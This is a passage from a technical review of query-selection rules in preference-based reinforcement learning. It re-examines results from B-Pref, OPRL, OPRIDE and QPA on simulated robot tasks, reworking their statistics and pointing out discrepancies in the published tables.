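Earlier experiments, including those in *PEBBLE*, mostly used a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* around a scripted teacher with five adjustable faults, and tested one fault at a time to show the effect of each.

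| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total true reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with odds that favour the better segment |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines the query if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

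The Stoc and Myopic teachers both come from the Bradley-Terry model, with the total $R(\sigma^i)$ replaced by

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i,$$

where $r_t^i$ is the true reward at step $t$ of segment $i$, and each segment has $H$ steps. This adds two settings. The first, $\beta$, controls consistency: at zero the teacher answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the teacher always picks the better segment. Stoc uses $\beta = 1$. The second, $\gamma$, discounts the earlier steps. Myopic uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so in a clip of 50 steps the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

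Skip and Equal need a threshold for what counts as enough reward or a close result. A fixed number would suit some tasks and not others, so the threshold depends on how well the agent is doing:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times \bar R,$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\bar R$ is the agent's current average return. Suppose the four-legged robot earns 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. An average 50-step clip then earns 25 points, and the Equal teacher calls a tie if two clips differ by less than 2.5.

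At the same stage of training, the Stoc teacher would pick the better of two clips about 92% of the time if they differed by 2.5 points, and about 73% of the time if they differed by one. Most of its errors therefore fall on close pairs, while the Mistake teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. This should matter for entropy sampling, which selects pairs with predictions near 50:50. If the reward model is roughly right, Stoc is least reliable on these pairs.

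### Tasks and scores

The benchmark has four tasks. Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots built on MuJoCo. Button Press and Sweep Into come from Meta-world, where a robot arm must push a button in the first task and sweep an object into a hole in the second. In all four, the agent receives measurements of joints and objects instead of images, and the hidden true reward gives points at almost every step. Lee and colleagues chose this setup to keep problems of vision and exploration out of the comparison. The frequent rewards also prevent most of the empty, tied clips that made selection difficult in Clarke's lava task and in Atari games with rare rewards.

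The label budgets range from 500 to 2,000 for the walking robots and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the arm. For the walking robots, PEBBLE always spreads its labels over ten sessions. The selection rule is used in only nine of them, because PEBBLE picks its first batch uniformly, as Hu and colleagues describe.

The score is the normalized return for the walking robots and the share of successful attempts for the arm. The main charts show the interquartile mean over ten runs, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If two runs out of ten collapse to 0.1 and the other eight reach 0.8, the ordinary mean is 0.66 but the interquartile mean is 0.8. The interquartile mean depends less on a few unlucky runs, but it could hide a real benefit if a selection rule mainly prevents collapses, so it helps that the supplement also includes the ordinary mean and the median.

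The benchmark's main comparison was between learning systems that all used disagreement sampling, so it provides no evidence on whether choosing queries by uncertainty helps. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' on-policy system, in most settings, but both often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On Walker with the Mistake teacher, PEBBLE barely improved when the team had it assume a 10% error rate, as Christiano and colleagues had.

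### Six selection rules on one robot

Lee and colleagues tested query selection in a separate experiment on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs per condition. They tried uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling, along with three rules designed to choose varied queries.

Coverage sampling treats each candidate pair as a point, formed by joining all the states in both clips, and chooses a set of points such that every candidate is close to a chosen one. It does not use the reward model. The two hybrid rules first keep the most uncertain pairs, by disagreement or by entropy, and then apply coverage sampling to those. They are meant to avoid selecting near-copies, which should be a serious problem when the system selects 200 queries at once.

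Disagreement and entropy sampling performed better than the other rules. Coverage-based selection didn't improve on uniform sampling and took longer to run. The results are in charts with 95% confidence intervals, with no table of scores. The written summary gives a single conclusion for the whole comparison, and doesn't include the size of the gain or whether it shrank with the less reliable teachers.

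The failure of the coverage rules is surprising if near-copies are a major reason that uncertainty sampling works less well than expected. Near-copies may have done little harm on this task. Exploration had already produced varied behaviour, and the rules picked from a random batch, so perhaps few candidates were near-copies.

Another possible explanation is that the rule measured variety badly. Hu and colleagues describe each state of the robot as 58 numbers, so a pair of 50-step clips becomes a point with 5,800 coordinates. Two clips of the same gait, one starting half a stride later, would be far apart in that space, although a teacher would see the same walk. Lee and colleagues also note that swapping the two clips in a pair moves the point, even though the question is the same. They expected this to matter little, because the same two clips would rarely come up in both orders. The experiment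 is therefore stronger evidence against this way of measuring variety than against variety as a goal.

Entropy sampling did well with a single reward model, so a team that only wanted the gain on Quadruped might not need an ensemble to choose its queries, at least if its teacher answers consistently.

Lee and colleagues also varied when the teacher answered. Keeping the total number of queries fixed, they compared equal sessions with schedules that doubled or halved the size of the first session. Neither change helped much in most tasks. The 2017 and 2018 systems had used more queries early on, but this result gives little reason to think that a different schedule would have made disagreement sampling work.

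### More ties and better walking

With the Equal teacher, Lee and colleagues counted how often each rule's queries ended in a tie, meaning the teacher expressed no preference. On Quadruped with 2,000 queries, the uncertainty-based rules produced more ties than the others, but their agents earned higher returns. The team attributes the higher returns to how much information uncertain queries provide to the reward model, even though more of them end in ties.

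The loss function shows when this is true. Training on a label changes the predicted difference in total reward between the two segments in proportion to $P - y$, where $P$ is the model's predicted probability that the first segment is better and $y$ is the label. Suppose three models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A tie ($y = 0.5$) moves the first and third predictions towards 0.5, which reduces the disagreement. If all three models already predict 0.5, a tie changes nothing. The explanation therefore works well for disagreement sampling but less well for entropy sampling, which selects pairs with predictions near 0.5.

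Ties may help entropy sampling by preventing misleading labels. The Oracle teacher has to choose a winner even when two clips differ by a fraction of a point, which was also a problem in Enduro. On Quadruped, agents did better with the Equal teacher than with the Oracle, so forcing a choice between nearly equal clips seems to do some harm. Entropy sampling favours close pairs, so it should gain the most from a teacher that can call them ties.

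The better walking could also have caused some of the extra ties. The tie threshold rises with the agent's return, from 2 points for an agent earning 400 points per episode to 4 points for one earning 800. A rule that produces a better agent will therefore tend to get more ties later in training, regardless of which queries it selects. Comparing ties in the first few sessions, before the agents' returns had separated, would show how much of the difference came from the selection rule.

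These ties were probably more useful than the ones in Clarke's lava task, which were mostly between two clips that earned no reward. On Quadruped, even a mediocre clip earns some reward for staying upright and moving forward. Two tied clips may show quite different movements, and it is useful for the model to learn that they are equally good.

### Two readings of the same work

*B-Pref* has four tasks, but its published comparison of selection rules covers only Quadruped, the task on which *PEBBLE* had already reported a clear advantage for uncertainty. *B-Pref* therefore confirms that result on the same robot, with new budgets and more rules, but doesn't show whether the advantage extends to other tasks.

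Later papers give conflicting accounts of the evidence. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) say they used disagreement sampling throughout because it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the methods in *B-Pref*. The same sentence appears in the longer version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). Hu and colleagues, however, write that such sampling rules "often only marginally outperform" random selection. *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that many of the proposed rules "fail to enhance performance".

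The experiment doesn't fully support the first reading, because "reliably" suggests a result that held across tasks and *B-Pref* compared the rules on only one task. Entropy sampling also did well, and the written results don't rank disagreement sampling above it. Metcalf and colleagues later used disagreement sampling on Walker, Cheetah, Button Press and Sweep Into as well as Quadruped. The published evidence showed no extra gain from it on Walker and Cheetah.

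Hu and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues and *PEBBLE* here, not *B-Pref*. Their word "marginally" fairly describes the results on Atari, Walker and Cheetah, but not on Quadruped, where *PEBBLE* reported a clear win. Later in the paper, Hu and colleagues say an ensemble may help on complex tasks and cite the same two sources, but only *PEBBLE* supports this, since Ibarz and colleagues reported no gain.

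If uniform sampling scored a normalized return of 0.5 on Quadruped, another selection rule would need to score about 0.7 or 0.8 for a single comparison, with ten runs per rule, to separate them with confidence. Metcalf and colleagues report that PEBBLE with 500 labels had a normalized return of 0.56 on this task, averaged over training, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across ten runs. Hu and colleagues' figures for 1,000 labels imply a standard deviation of about 0.33. With ten runs per rule, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two means would be roughly ±0.2 using the first standard deviation and ±0.3 using the second. The interquartile mean would give a somewhat different interval, but probably not a much narrower one.

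A single comparison of this size would therefore miss a modest but useful gain. On Quadruped, however, the advantage appeared at three budgets (1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 queries) for both disagreement and entropy sampling. The results for the two rules aren't independent, because each experiment compared both with the same uniform runs, but agreement at three budgets makes chance a less likely explanation. The gain is probably real, and it is the strongest positive result up to 2021. The two papers' written results don't establish how many labels it would save.

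Disagreement sampling nevertheless became a standard setting. Hu and colleagues used it for PEBBLE and for SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that also learns from unlabelled clips, because the original papers had used it. Comparing systems that all use the same selection rule can't show what the rule contributes. The missing tests would have been simple to set up, because the benchmark code that Lee and colleagues released includes the other three tasks and a switch for uniform, disagreement or entropy sampling.

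## Choosing queries from a fixed dataset, 2023

In the experiments so far, the selection rule also affected which segments were available later. Shin and colleagues avoided this by drawing every query from a stored dataset. Their method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), uses offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns entirely from recorded behaviour. They proposed it for tasks where trial and error is slow or unsafe, but it is also a good test of query selection.

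OPRL has four steps:

1. The teacher labels a few random pairs of segments, and the system trains a first reward model on them.
2. The system scores many random pairs, sends the top scorers to the teacher and trains the reward model further. It repeats this for several rounds.
3. The reward model assigns a reward to every step in the dataset.
4. An offline learner trains a policy on the dataset with those rewards.

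The policy appears only in the last step, so it can't affect which queries are available. Every rule chooses from the same recorded behaviour, so any difference between two agents must come from their labels, their reward models or chance. A fixed pool also removes an advantage that uniform sampling had in 2017, when random queries automatically kept up with the improving agent. But an offline test can't detect any benefit from labels that lead the agent to new and better behaviour.

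### Two posteriors and two rules

Shin and colleagues compared two approximate posteriors: an ensemble of seven reward models, and dropout applied to the last layer of a single network to give 30 predictions for each pair. They combined each with disagreement sampling and with information gain, and compared the four combinations with uniform sampling.

A scripted teacher answered the queries, and the label budgets were small. On Maze2D-Medium, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, the teacher labelled 5 random pairs and then 10 selected ones. On Halfcheetah, it labelled 50 random pairs and then 10 more in each of 15 rounds. Shin and colleagues ran each condition three times. They scaled the scores so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and the same offline learner trained on the true reward gets 100. The table shows the score for uniform sampling, then the difference in points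 between each active rule and uniform sampling. On Maze2D-Umaze, for example, ensemble disagreement scored 93.5, which is 15.3 points above uniform sampling.

| Task | Uniform (score) | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | +15.3 | +11.0 | +9.8 | −16.9 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | +14.8 | −0.6 | −19.0 | −27.2 |
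| Halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | +17.6 | +4.5 | −11.7 | −4.4 |
| Flow-Merge | 110.1 | −21.1 | −18.0 | −23.9 | −25.9 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 79.6 | +25.4 | +79.2 | −31.1 | −14.2 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 111.4 | −20.4 | +1.4 | −25.4 | +2.5 |
| Halfcheetah-expert | 104.3 | +72.1 | +20.3 | −18.3 | +25.0 |

The first five rows are the tasks Shin and colleagues chose for their main comparison. The last two come from eleven other tasks. The ending of each Halfcheetah name describes the policy that produced the data, so "random" means the recorded robot moved at random.

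Across all 16 tasks, ensemble disagreement scored higher than uniform sampling on 14, by a median of about 7 points. Ensemble information gain scored higher on 10. Dropout did worse than uniform sampling on most tasks. Its disagreement version scored higher on 4 and tied on 1, and its information-gain version scored higher on 6.

Ensemble disagreement beat uniform random sampling on four of the five main tasks, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did so on all five. On the exception, Flow-Merge, which involves directing traffic where two roads join, uniform sampling scored 110.1 and ensemble disagreement scored 89.0. Their results section correctly names uniform sampling as the best rule on that task.

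### Tasks that need no learned reward

The largest gap in favour of disagreement was 72 points, on Halfcheetah-expert. A better reward model probably doesn't explain this gap, because an agent on this task doesn't need an informative reward. Before comparing selection rules, Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in 17 datasets with zeros or with a constant, the dataset's average reward. On Halfcheetah-expert, the agent earned 468 points with the true reward, 493 with zeros and 511 with the constant. The constant also beat the true reward on four of the five Hopper tasks, in which a one-legged robot hops forward.

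The cause lies in how the offline learner works. Shin and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results than expected. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average over the dataset of

$$\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the total expected from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, every weight is 1, and AWR simply copies the data. When an expert produced the data, copying is a good strategy.

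Even a constant reward can carry information about the task. If recordings stop when the robot falls, a positive constant reward adds up to a higher total in longer recordings. AWR then gives more weight to the actions that kept the robot upright.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect with five other offline learners on dozens of datasets. Agents often did well with zero rewards, random rewards or even the true rewards with their signs reversed. Most offline learners are pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions whose results aren't in the data. This keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which is often good. In one example, an agent has to reach a key on a grid without touching lava. The recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, so a pessimistic learner favours the longer recordings, which end nearer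 the key. It reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards, while an agent that only copies the data fails.

If an agent performs as well with no reward as with the true one, improving the reward model can't improve the agent, so the task can't show whether one set of queries is better than another. A poor learned reward could still make the agent perform worse, which may explain some of the gaps in scores. On Hopper-expert, disagreement scored 93 and uniform sampling 69, but the constant reward would have scored 108 on the same scale. Li and colleagues recommend testing offline learners with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to find out how much of their performance comes from the data.

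### The count where reward matters

Shin and colleagues chose their five main tasks because the agent did clearly worse without an informative reward. Recounting on these tasks alone gives a different picture of the size of the gain:

| Rule | Ahead of uniform, all 16 tasks | Median difference | Ahead, five main tasks | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 14 | +7.4 | 4 | +15.3 |
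| Ensemble, information gain | 10 | +1.4 | 3 | +4.5 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 4 | −5.5 | 1 | −19.0 |
| Dropout, information gain | 6 | −3.8 | 0 | −16.9 |

The median gain from ensemble disagreement doubles, as expected if the other eleven tasks were obscuring a real effect. However, two of the four wins are hard to interpret. On Halfcheetah-random, the agent with the true reward earned only 11 points, while another offline learner earned about 11,300 from the expert dataset. All the agents trained on the random data could barely run, and disagreement's 17.6-point advantage amounts to about 52 points of actual return. On Kitchen-Complete, where a robot arm operates a kettle, a microwave and other objects, the true-reward agent scored only about 0.3, so disagreement's advantage is less than 0.1.

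The two mazes are better evidence because the reward mattered a great deal there. Disagreement led by about 15 points on both, but Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, and by this measure the lead shrinks to 6.7 points on Umaze and 0.8 on Medium. Disagreement was ahead on all fifteen tasks for which they give this measure, but by a median of only 2.3 points, and those tasks don't include Flow-Merge, where it had lost.

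With three runs, their formula for the interquartile mean implies that the middle score is twice the interquartile mean minus the ordinary mean. If both sets of scores describe the same runs, the middle run with uniform sampling scored about 101 on Umaze and 110 on Medium, against 99 and 96 with disagreement. Uniform sampling would then have had the lower average because of one very poor run on each maze. Preventing poor runs would be useful, but one bad run in three is weak evidence that disagreement does this. The two sets of scores also can't describe the same runs on every task, because on Kitchen-Complete the same calculation would require a run to score below the lowest possible score.

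### Better reward models and worse agents

A fixed dataset also lets researchers test each reward model more directly, by checking how often it predicts the teacher's preference on pairs it hasn't seen. After ten rounds, ensemble disagreement produced a more accurate reward model than uniform sampling on all six tasks that Shin and colleagues measured. Accuracy was 78.3% against 68.6% on Maze2D-Medium, and 94.2% against 87.3% on Halfcheetah. This advantage is more consistent than any in the agents' scores, and it suggests that disagreement sampling did find useful queries.

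Dropout disagreement also produced more accurate reward models than uniform sampling on all six tasks, but the resulting agents usually did worse. On Maze2D-Medium, its reward model reached 79.5% accuracy, but the agent scored 52.6, against 71.6 for uniform sampling. On Flow-Merge, ensemble disagreement also produced a more accurate reward model but a worse agent. High average accuracy over recorded segments evidently isn't enough if the reward model is wrong about the few places that determine how the agent behaves, such as the area around the target in a maze.

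The advantage of ensembles over dropout also depended on the offline learner. Shin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the value of each action and deliberately underestimates it for actions missing from the data. Ensemble disagreement scored higher than uniform sampling on three of the five main tasks, and dropout disagreement scored higher than uniform sampling on four. On Maze2D-Umaze, ensemble disagreement fell to 54.8, while uniform sampling scored 87.0 and dropout disagreement 102.3.

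OPRL chooses its queries before it trains a policy, so changing the offline learner doesn't affect how informative those queries are about the reward. The reversal must come from how each learner uses the rewards or from variation between runs. The ensemble's agents may also have benefited from averaging several networks, as in 2017, regardless of the quality of their queries. The results support using an ensemble with AWR, but they don't show that ensembles generally choose better queries than dropout.

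### Changing the settings

Shin and colleagues varied the number of labels on Halfcheetah-random. These scores are interquartile means and appear to be actual returns rather than percentages.

| Setting | Uniform | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 initial queries | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| 50 initial queries | 34.2 | 41.6 |
| 100 initial queries | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| 5 queries per round | 19.9 | 31.1 |
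| 10 queries per round | 34.2 | 41.6 |
| 20 queries per round | 26.9 | 32.5 |

Disagreement scored higher than random selection with all three initial budgets, but clearly higher with only one. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, and that 100 are enough for a good reward model without any selection. This fits Clarke's idea that selection helps only after the ensemble has learned something and before the task is solved. Noise is an equally plausible explanation. Raising the number of random queries per round from 10 to 20 lowered the score by 7.3 points, about as much as the 7.4 points that disagreement added at the standard setting. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to other settings, which they had tuned for 10 queries per round. If these scores are actual returns, the 7.4-point gain is only about 2.5 points on the 0-to-100 scale.

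They tested ensembles of three, seven and fourteen models on Hopper-medium. The returns were 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100 with disagreement sampling, and varied less with information gain, at 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. A constant reward gave a return of 1,193 on this task, higher than all of these, so the results are little evidence of how many models query selection needs.

### Labels from six people

In a pilot study, six people each labelled 100 random pairs of segments from Maze2D-Medium in advance, because updating the ensemble between questions took too long. Shin and colleagues then trained agents on 15 of those labels, picked either at random or by one of the four active rules.

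Uniform sampling did better than ensemble disagreement for four of the six people. Its average score was 119.8, and the six disagreement scores average 117.8 (the paper prints 117.25). An agent with the true reward scored 134.6. When Shin and colleagues combined all 600 labels into one pool, disagreement scored only 0.1 points higher than uniform sampling (122.6 versus 122.5). Their main text cites the 122.6 as a sign that disagreement performed best.

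They argue that selection needs a larger pool, since choosing 15 pairs from 100 offers less to gain than choosing them from a full dataset. The combined pool fits this argument, but it is only one comparison. The study shows that people can train a good agent with very few labels, but it provides no evidence that choosing those labels by uncertainty helps.

### Later offline comparisons

The best support for uncertainty-based selection from a fixed dataset came a year later. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) counted how many labels each selection rule needed to bring the agent within 20 points of the best possible score. Their disagreement rule picks the pair on which any two reward models differ most. They ran each experiment six times and report 95% confidence intervals.

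| Task | Uniform | Uncertainty | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a small artificial problem | 32 ± 4 | 30 ± 4 | 6% |
| Gridworld | 105 ± 11 | 66 ± 7 | 37% |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 ± 7 | 53 ± 5 | 42% |
| Halfcheetah-random | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 34% |

Uncertainty-based selection saved over a third of the labels on three of four tasks, which is a substantial gain, and the two methods' intervals don't overlap on those three. On a fifth task, a simulation of treating patients with sepsis, uncertainty-based selection needed 642 labels to reach the target, and uniform sampling never reached it.

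Pace and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The part of this limit that comes from errors in the reward is proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of labels and $\alpha$ is 1 for uniform sampling and at most 1 for uncertainty-based selection. The number of labels needed to keep this part the same is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the savings on the last three tasks would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.8. The theory doesn't predict that value, and it allows $\alpha = 1$, which would mean no gain. The limit also covers only the worst case, so uncertainty-based selection could still do worse than uniform sampling in a particular experiment.

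Selection may have been more valuable in their system because their agent subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the reward models disagree. Queries that reduce disagreement therefore also reduce the penalty, which wouldn't happen in OPRL.

Other comparisons found a much smaller benefit. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets for a simulated robot arm because agents did too well with wrong rewards on the old ones. They compared OPRL with a plain reward model trained on random pairs, using eight tasks and six runs. With 500 labels, the average success rate was 42.5% for OPRL and 40.4% for the plain model. With 1,000 labels, it was 43.0% and 43.8%. Choi and colleagues call OPRL's improvement small and attribute it to more consistent reward models, since OPRL also trains several of them.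 As on several Atari games, extra labels helped little, which left little room for better query selection to help. Doubling the labels raised the plain model's average by only 3.4 points.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a scripted teacher that declines to compare segments with similar total rewards. In their main results, OPRL beat a plain reward model on all nine tasks, often by a wide margin. On Dial-turn, for example, OPRL succeeded 57.33% of the time and the plain model 14.46%. But another table lists 57.33% for the plain model on Dial-turn with 1,000 queries, and it also lists OPRL's Sweep-into score as the plain model's. At least one of the tables must contain an error, so the size of OPRL's advantage is uncertain.

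Mu and colleagues' counts of declined queries show that disagreement sampling can choose queries that are hard to answer. On a hammering task, the teacher could answer only 12.7% of OPRL's queries, compared with 50.3% of the plain model's. When people labelled OPRL's queries for a walking robot, they gave a preference on 53% of them, and those preferences matched the true reward only 67% of the time. For queries that Mu and colleagues had chosen to be easier to judge, preferences matched 87% of the time. The test with people didn't include uniform sampling, but the results fit the concern from 2017 that pairs a reward model is uncertain about may also be hard for a person to judge.

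*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these comparisons and one of the best controlled, because it changed only the selection rule and kept the method of training the policy the same. With ten queries and five runs on each of seven robot-arm tasks, disagreement did better than random selection on three tasks and worse on four. Ten labels may be too few for an ensemble to produce useful uncertainty estimates. On a sweeping task, random queries scored 28.7 and disagreement scored 18.2, while an agent with zero reward everywhere scored 29.0.

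Yang and colleagues got much better results from the same number of labels by measuring disagreement about value, the total future reward that an agent can expect. They train a value function on each reward model, then pick the pair of recorded trajectories where the value functions disagree most about how much better one is than the other. This beat random selection and ordinary disagreement on all seven tasks, and raised the score on the sweeping task to 78.5. They argue that choosing by ordinary disagreement can use labels on uncertain rewards in places that a good policy would never visit.

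## Asking about what the current policy does, 2024 and 2025

Before Yang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues made a similar argument about agents that learn by trial and error. They used it to explain the weak gains from uncertainty-based rules. PEBBLE picks its queries from a replay buffer of the agent's old behaviour. By the time the teacher answers, the agent may no longer do anything like what the clips show. The label still improves the reward model, but in situations the agent no longer gets into. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. Their example is a robot that is trying to pick up blocks and gets sound advice about not harming people, which doesn't help it pick up a block.

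*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also suggests favouring queries about the current policy's behaviour to keep them relevant. Its overall view of uncertainty-based rules is more positive, though, because they seem to do better than random selection in many experiments.

### Eight questions on a flat map

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simple navigation task. The agent starts at (1, 1) on a square map and has to reach (10, 10), moving up to one unit along each axis at every step. The true reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, so the scripted teacher prefers the clip that stays closer to the goal. The teacher answers only eight queries, one per session, and each clip lasts five steps.

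They ran PEBBLE with uniform sampling, with disagreement sampling, and with what they call policy-aligned selection, which picks at random from the agent's most recent behaviour. All three versions chose the first query uniformly, so they differed in at most seven labels. They then plotted the second to fifth queries on a map of the places the current policy was visiting. The clips from uniform and disagreement sampling typically lay outside those places, while the policy-aligned clips lay inside them, and the agent trained on the policy-aligned clips learned much better. Its reward model didn't reproduce the true reward, but it penalized detours more strictly, which was more useful for finding the straight path.

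The experiment shows clearly how a label can be spent on behaviour unlike the agent's current behaviour. It explains less well why disagreement fails to beat uniform sampling, because uniform sampling had the same problem. For that explanation to work, the most uncertain pairs would have to be even further from current behaviour than an average pair in the buffer. This is plausible, since an ensemble may well disagree most about odd behaviour, but four queries on one small map can't establish it. Disagreement also had little chance to help here, because the three reward models had been trained on only one label when the second query was chosen and seven when the last was chosen.

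### The case for local accuracy

Hu and colleagues support their explanation with an error bound. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ produces. Suppose that the learned reward $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ on average over $d^\pi$. The agent also keeps an estimate $\hat Q$ of the total future reward that follows each action. Suppose that this estimate differs by at most $\alpha$, again on average over $d^\pi$, from the value that the learned reward really implies. Then

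$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q^\pi_{\hat r} \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $Q^\pi_r$ is the value under the true reward and $\gamma$ is the discount on each step of delay.

The proof splits the total error into a part from the wrong reward and a part from imperfect value learning, which is at most $\alpha$. The reward part is at most $\epsilon$ for the current step, $\gamma\epsilon$ for the next, $\gamma^2\epsilon$ for the one after, and so on, for a total of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This sum assumes that one more step of the policy leaves the distribution of visited states unchanged, as is roughly true of a robot in a steady gait. With the team's discount of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can become a value error of 1, which is 1% of the value of an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step.

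The bound deliberately excludes errors in places the policy never visits. The team offers it as intuition, not as a tight guarantee, and it has limits as a guide to choosing queries. It covers how well the agent can judge its present behaviour, but improving the policy requires judging actions the agent rarely takes. It also counts a constant added to every reward as an error, although comparisons can't reveal such a constant. And it gives no reason to prefer uncertain pairs, because the error is an average over current behaviour, and a random sample of that behaviour is the natural data for reducing it.

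Labels on old behaviour can also help PEBBLE's agent in a way the bound doesn't account for. The agent trains on the whole relabelled replay buffer, so a wrong reward on an old step can still distort what it learns. Restricting queries to recent behaviour makes more sense if the agent also does more of its training on that behaviour.

### The three changes in QPA

The remedy, query-policy alignment (QPA), therefore changes the training as well as the queries.

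The first change in QPA is a smaller pool of candidate queries. In Hu and colleagues' runs, PEBBLE chose queries from a buffer of 100 trajectories, each one full attempt at the task. QPA keeps only the latest 10 for the walking robots and 30 or 60 for the robot arm. On Walker, the teacher answered ten queries per session, with a session every 20,000 time steps. If an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, the agent finishes 20 between sessions, so QPA's pool holds only the last 10 of these, while PEBBLE's goes back five sessions.

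QPA picks queries at random from its small pool and trains a single reward model. The team chose this partly because training several reward models takes a lot of computation if each is as large as a language model.

The second change, hybrid experience replay, draws half of the agent's training steps from the recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. If the buffer holds 200 trajectories, the latest ten supply 5% of the steps under ordinary replay and about 53% under hybrid replay. Once the labels run out, QPA goes back to ordinary replay.

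The third change gets more training data from each label. QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every labelled pair of 50-step segments and gives them all the original pair's label. SURF had introduced an earlier version that cuts one pair per label.

### How much QPA gained

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which both used disagreement sampling with three reward models. They tested six tasks with walking or standing robots and three with the robot arm. They ran every condition five times, and a scripted teacher gave each system the same number of labels. The table shows average returns for the walking and standing robots in the upper rows and success rates for the arm in the last three.

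| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% |
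| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA had the highest average in every row of the table, and in the four other combinations of task and budget the team reports. On Walker-walk, it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150, which is 60% fewer. On Quadruped-run, it matched PEBBLE with 40% fewer labels.

Some of these leads are uncertain. On Quadruped-walk, QPA and PEBBLE both had standard deviations of about 300, so with five runs each, the 179-point lead is slightly smaller than its standard error. On the arm tasks, the leads over PEBBLE are 5 to 7 points, with standard errors of roughly 19 to 27. The leads on Walker are much clearer, at two to six times their standard errors.

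SURF's scores also show how much a system can gain without changing how it selects queries. With 60 labels on Walker-walk, SURF scored 544 and PEBBLE scored 205, although both selected queries by disagreement from the same kind of pool. The gain came from SURF's other techniques, one of which QPA includes in a stronger form. By 150 labels, QPA's lead over SURF had shrunk to 32 points, about half its standard error.

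The team also tried 100 labels from two people on Cheetah-run, and QPA again learned notably better than PEBBLE. The people could skip queries they found hard, and skipped queries didn't count towards the 100. Agents trained on these labels ran more naturally than agents trained with the scripted teacher, which sometimes rolled over. The scripted teacher scores only forward speed, so it had ranked a robot that was lying down and still sliding forward above one that was standing still.

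### Separating the pool from the rule

When Hu and colleagues added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE one at a time, the aligned queries improved the final results, but the full gain required combining them with hybrid replay. In a separate test on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, they changed only the queries. The queried behaviour was much more probable under the current policy with aligned queries than with PEBBLE's usual ones, for which the probability was low. The agents with aligned queries also did considerably better.

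If the aligned queries are random, as in QPA, this comparison still changes two things at once. PEBBLE chose queries by disagreement from a large pool, while the aligned version would have chosen them at random from a small, recent one. The advantage could come from the newer clips, from dropping disagreement sampling, or from both. Lee and colleagues had found that choosing by uncertainty neither helped nor hurt on Walker and Cheetah, so the newer clips probably account for most of the advantage on these robots.

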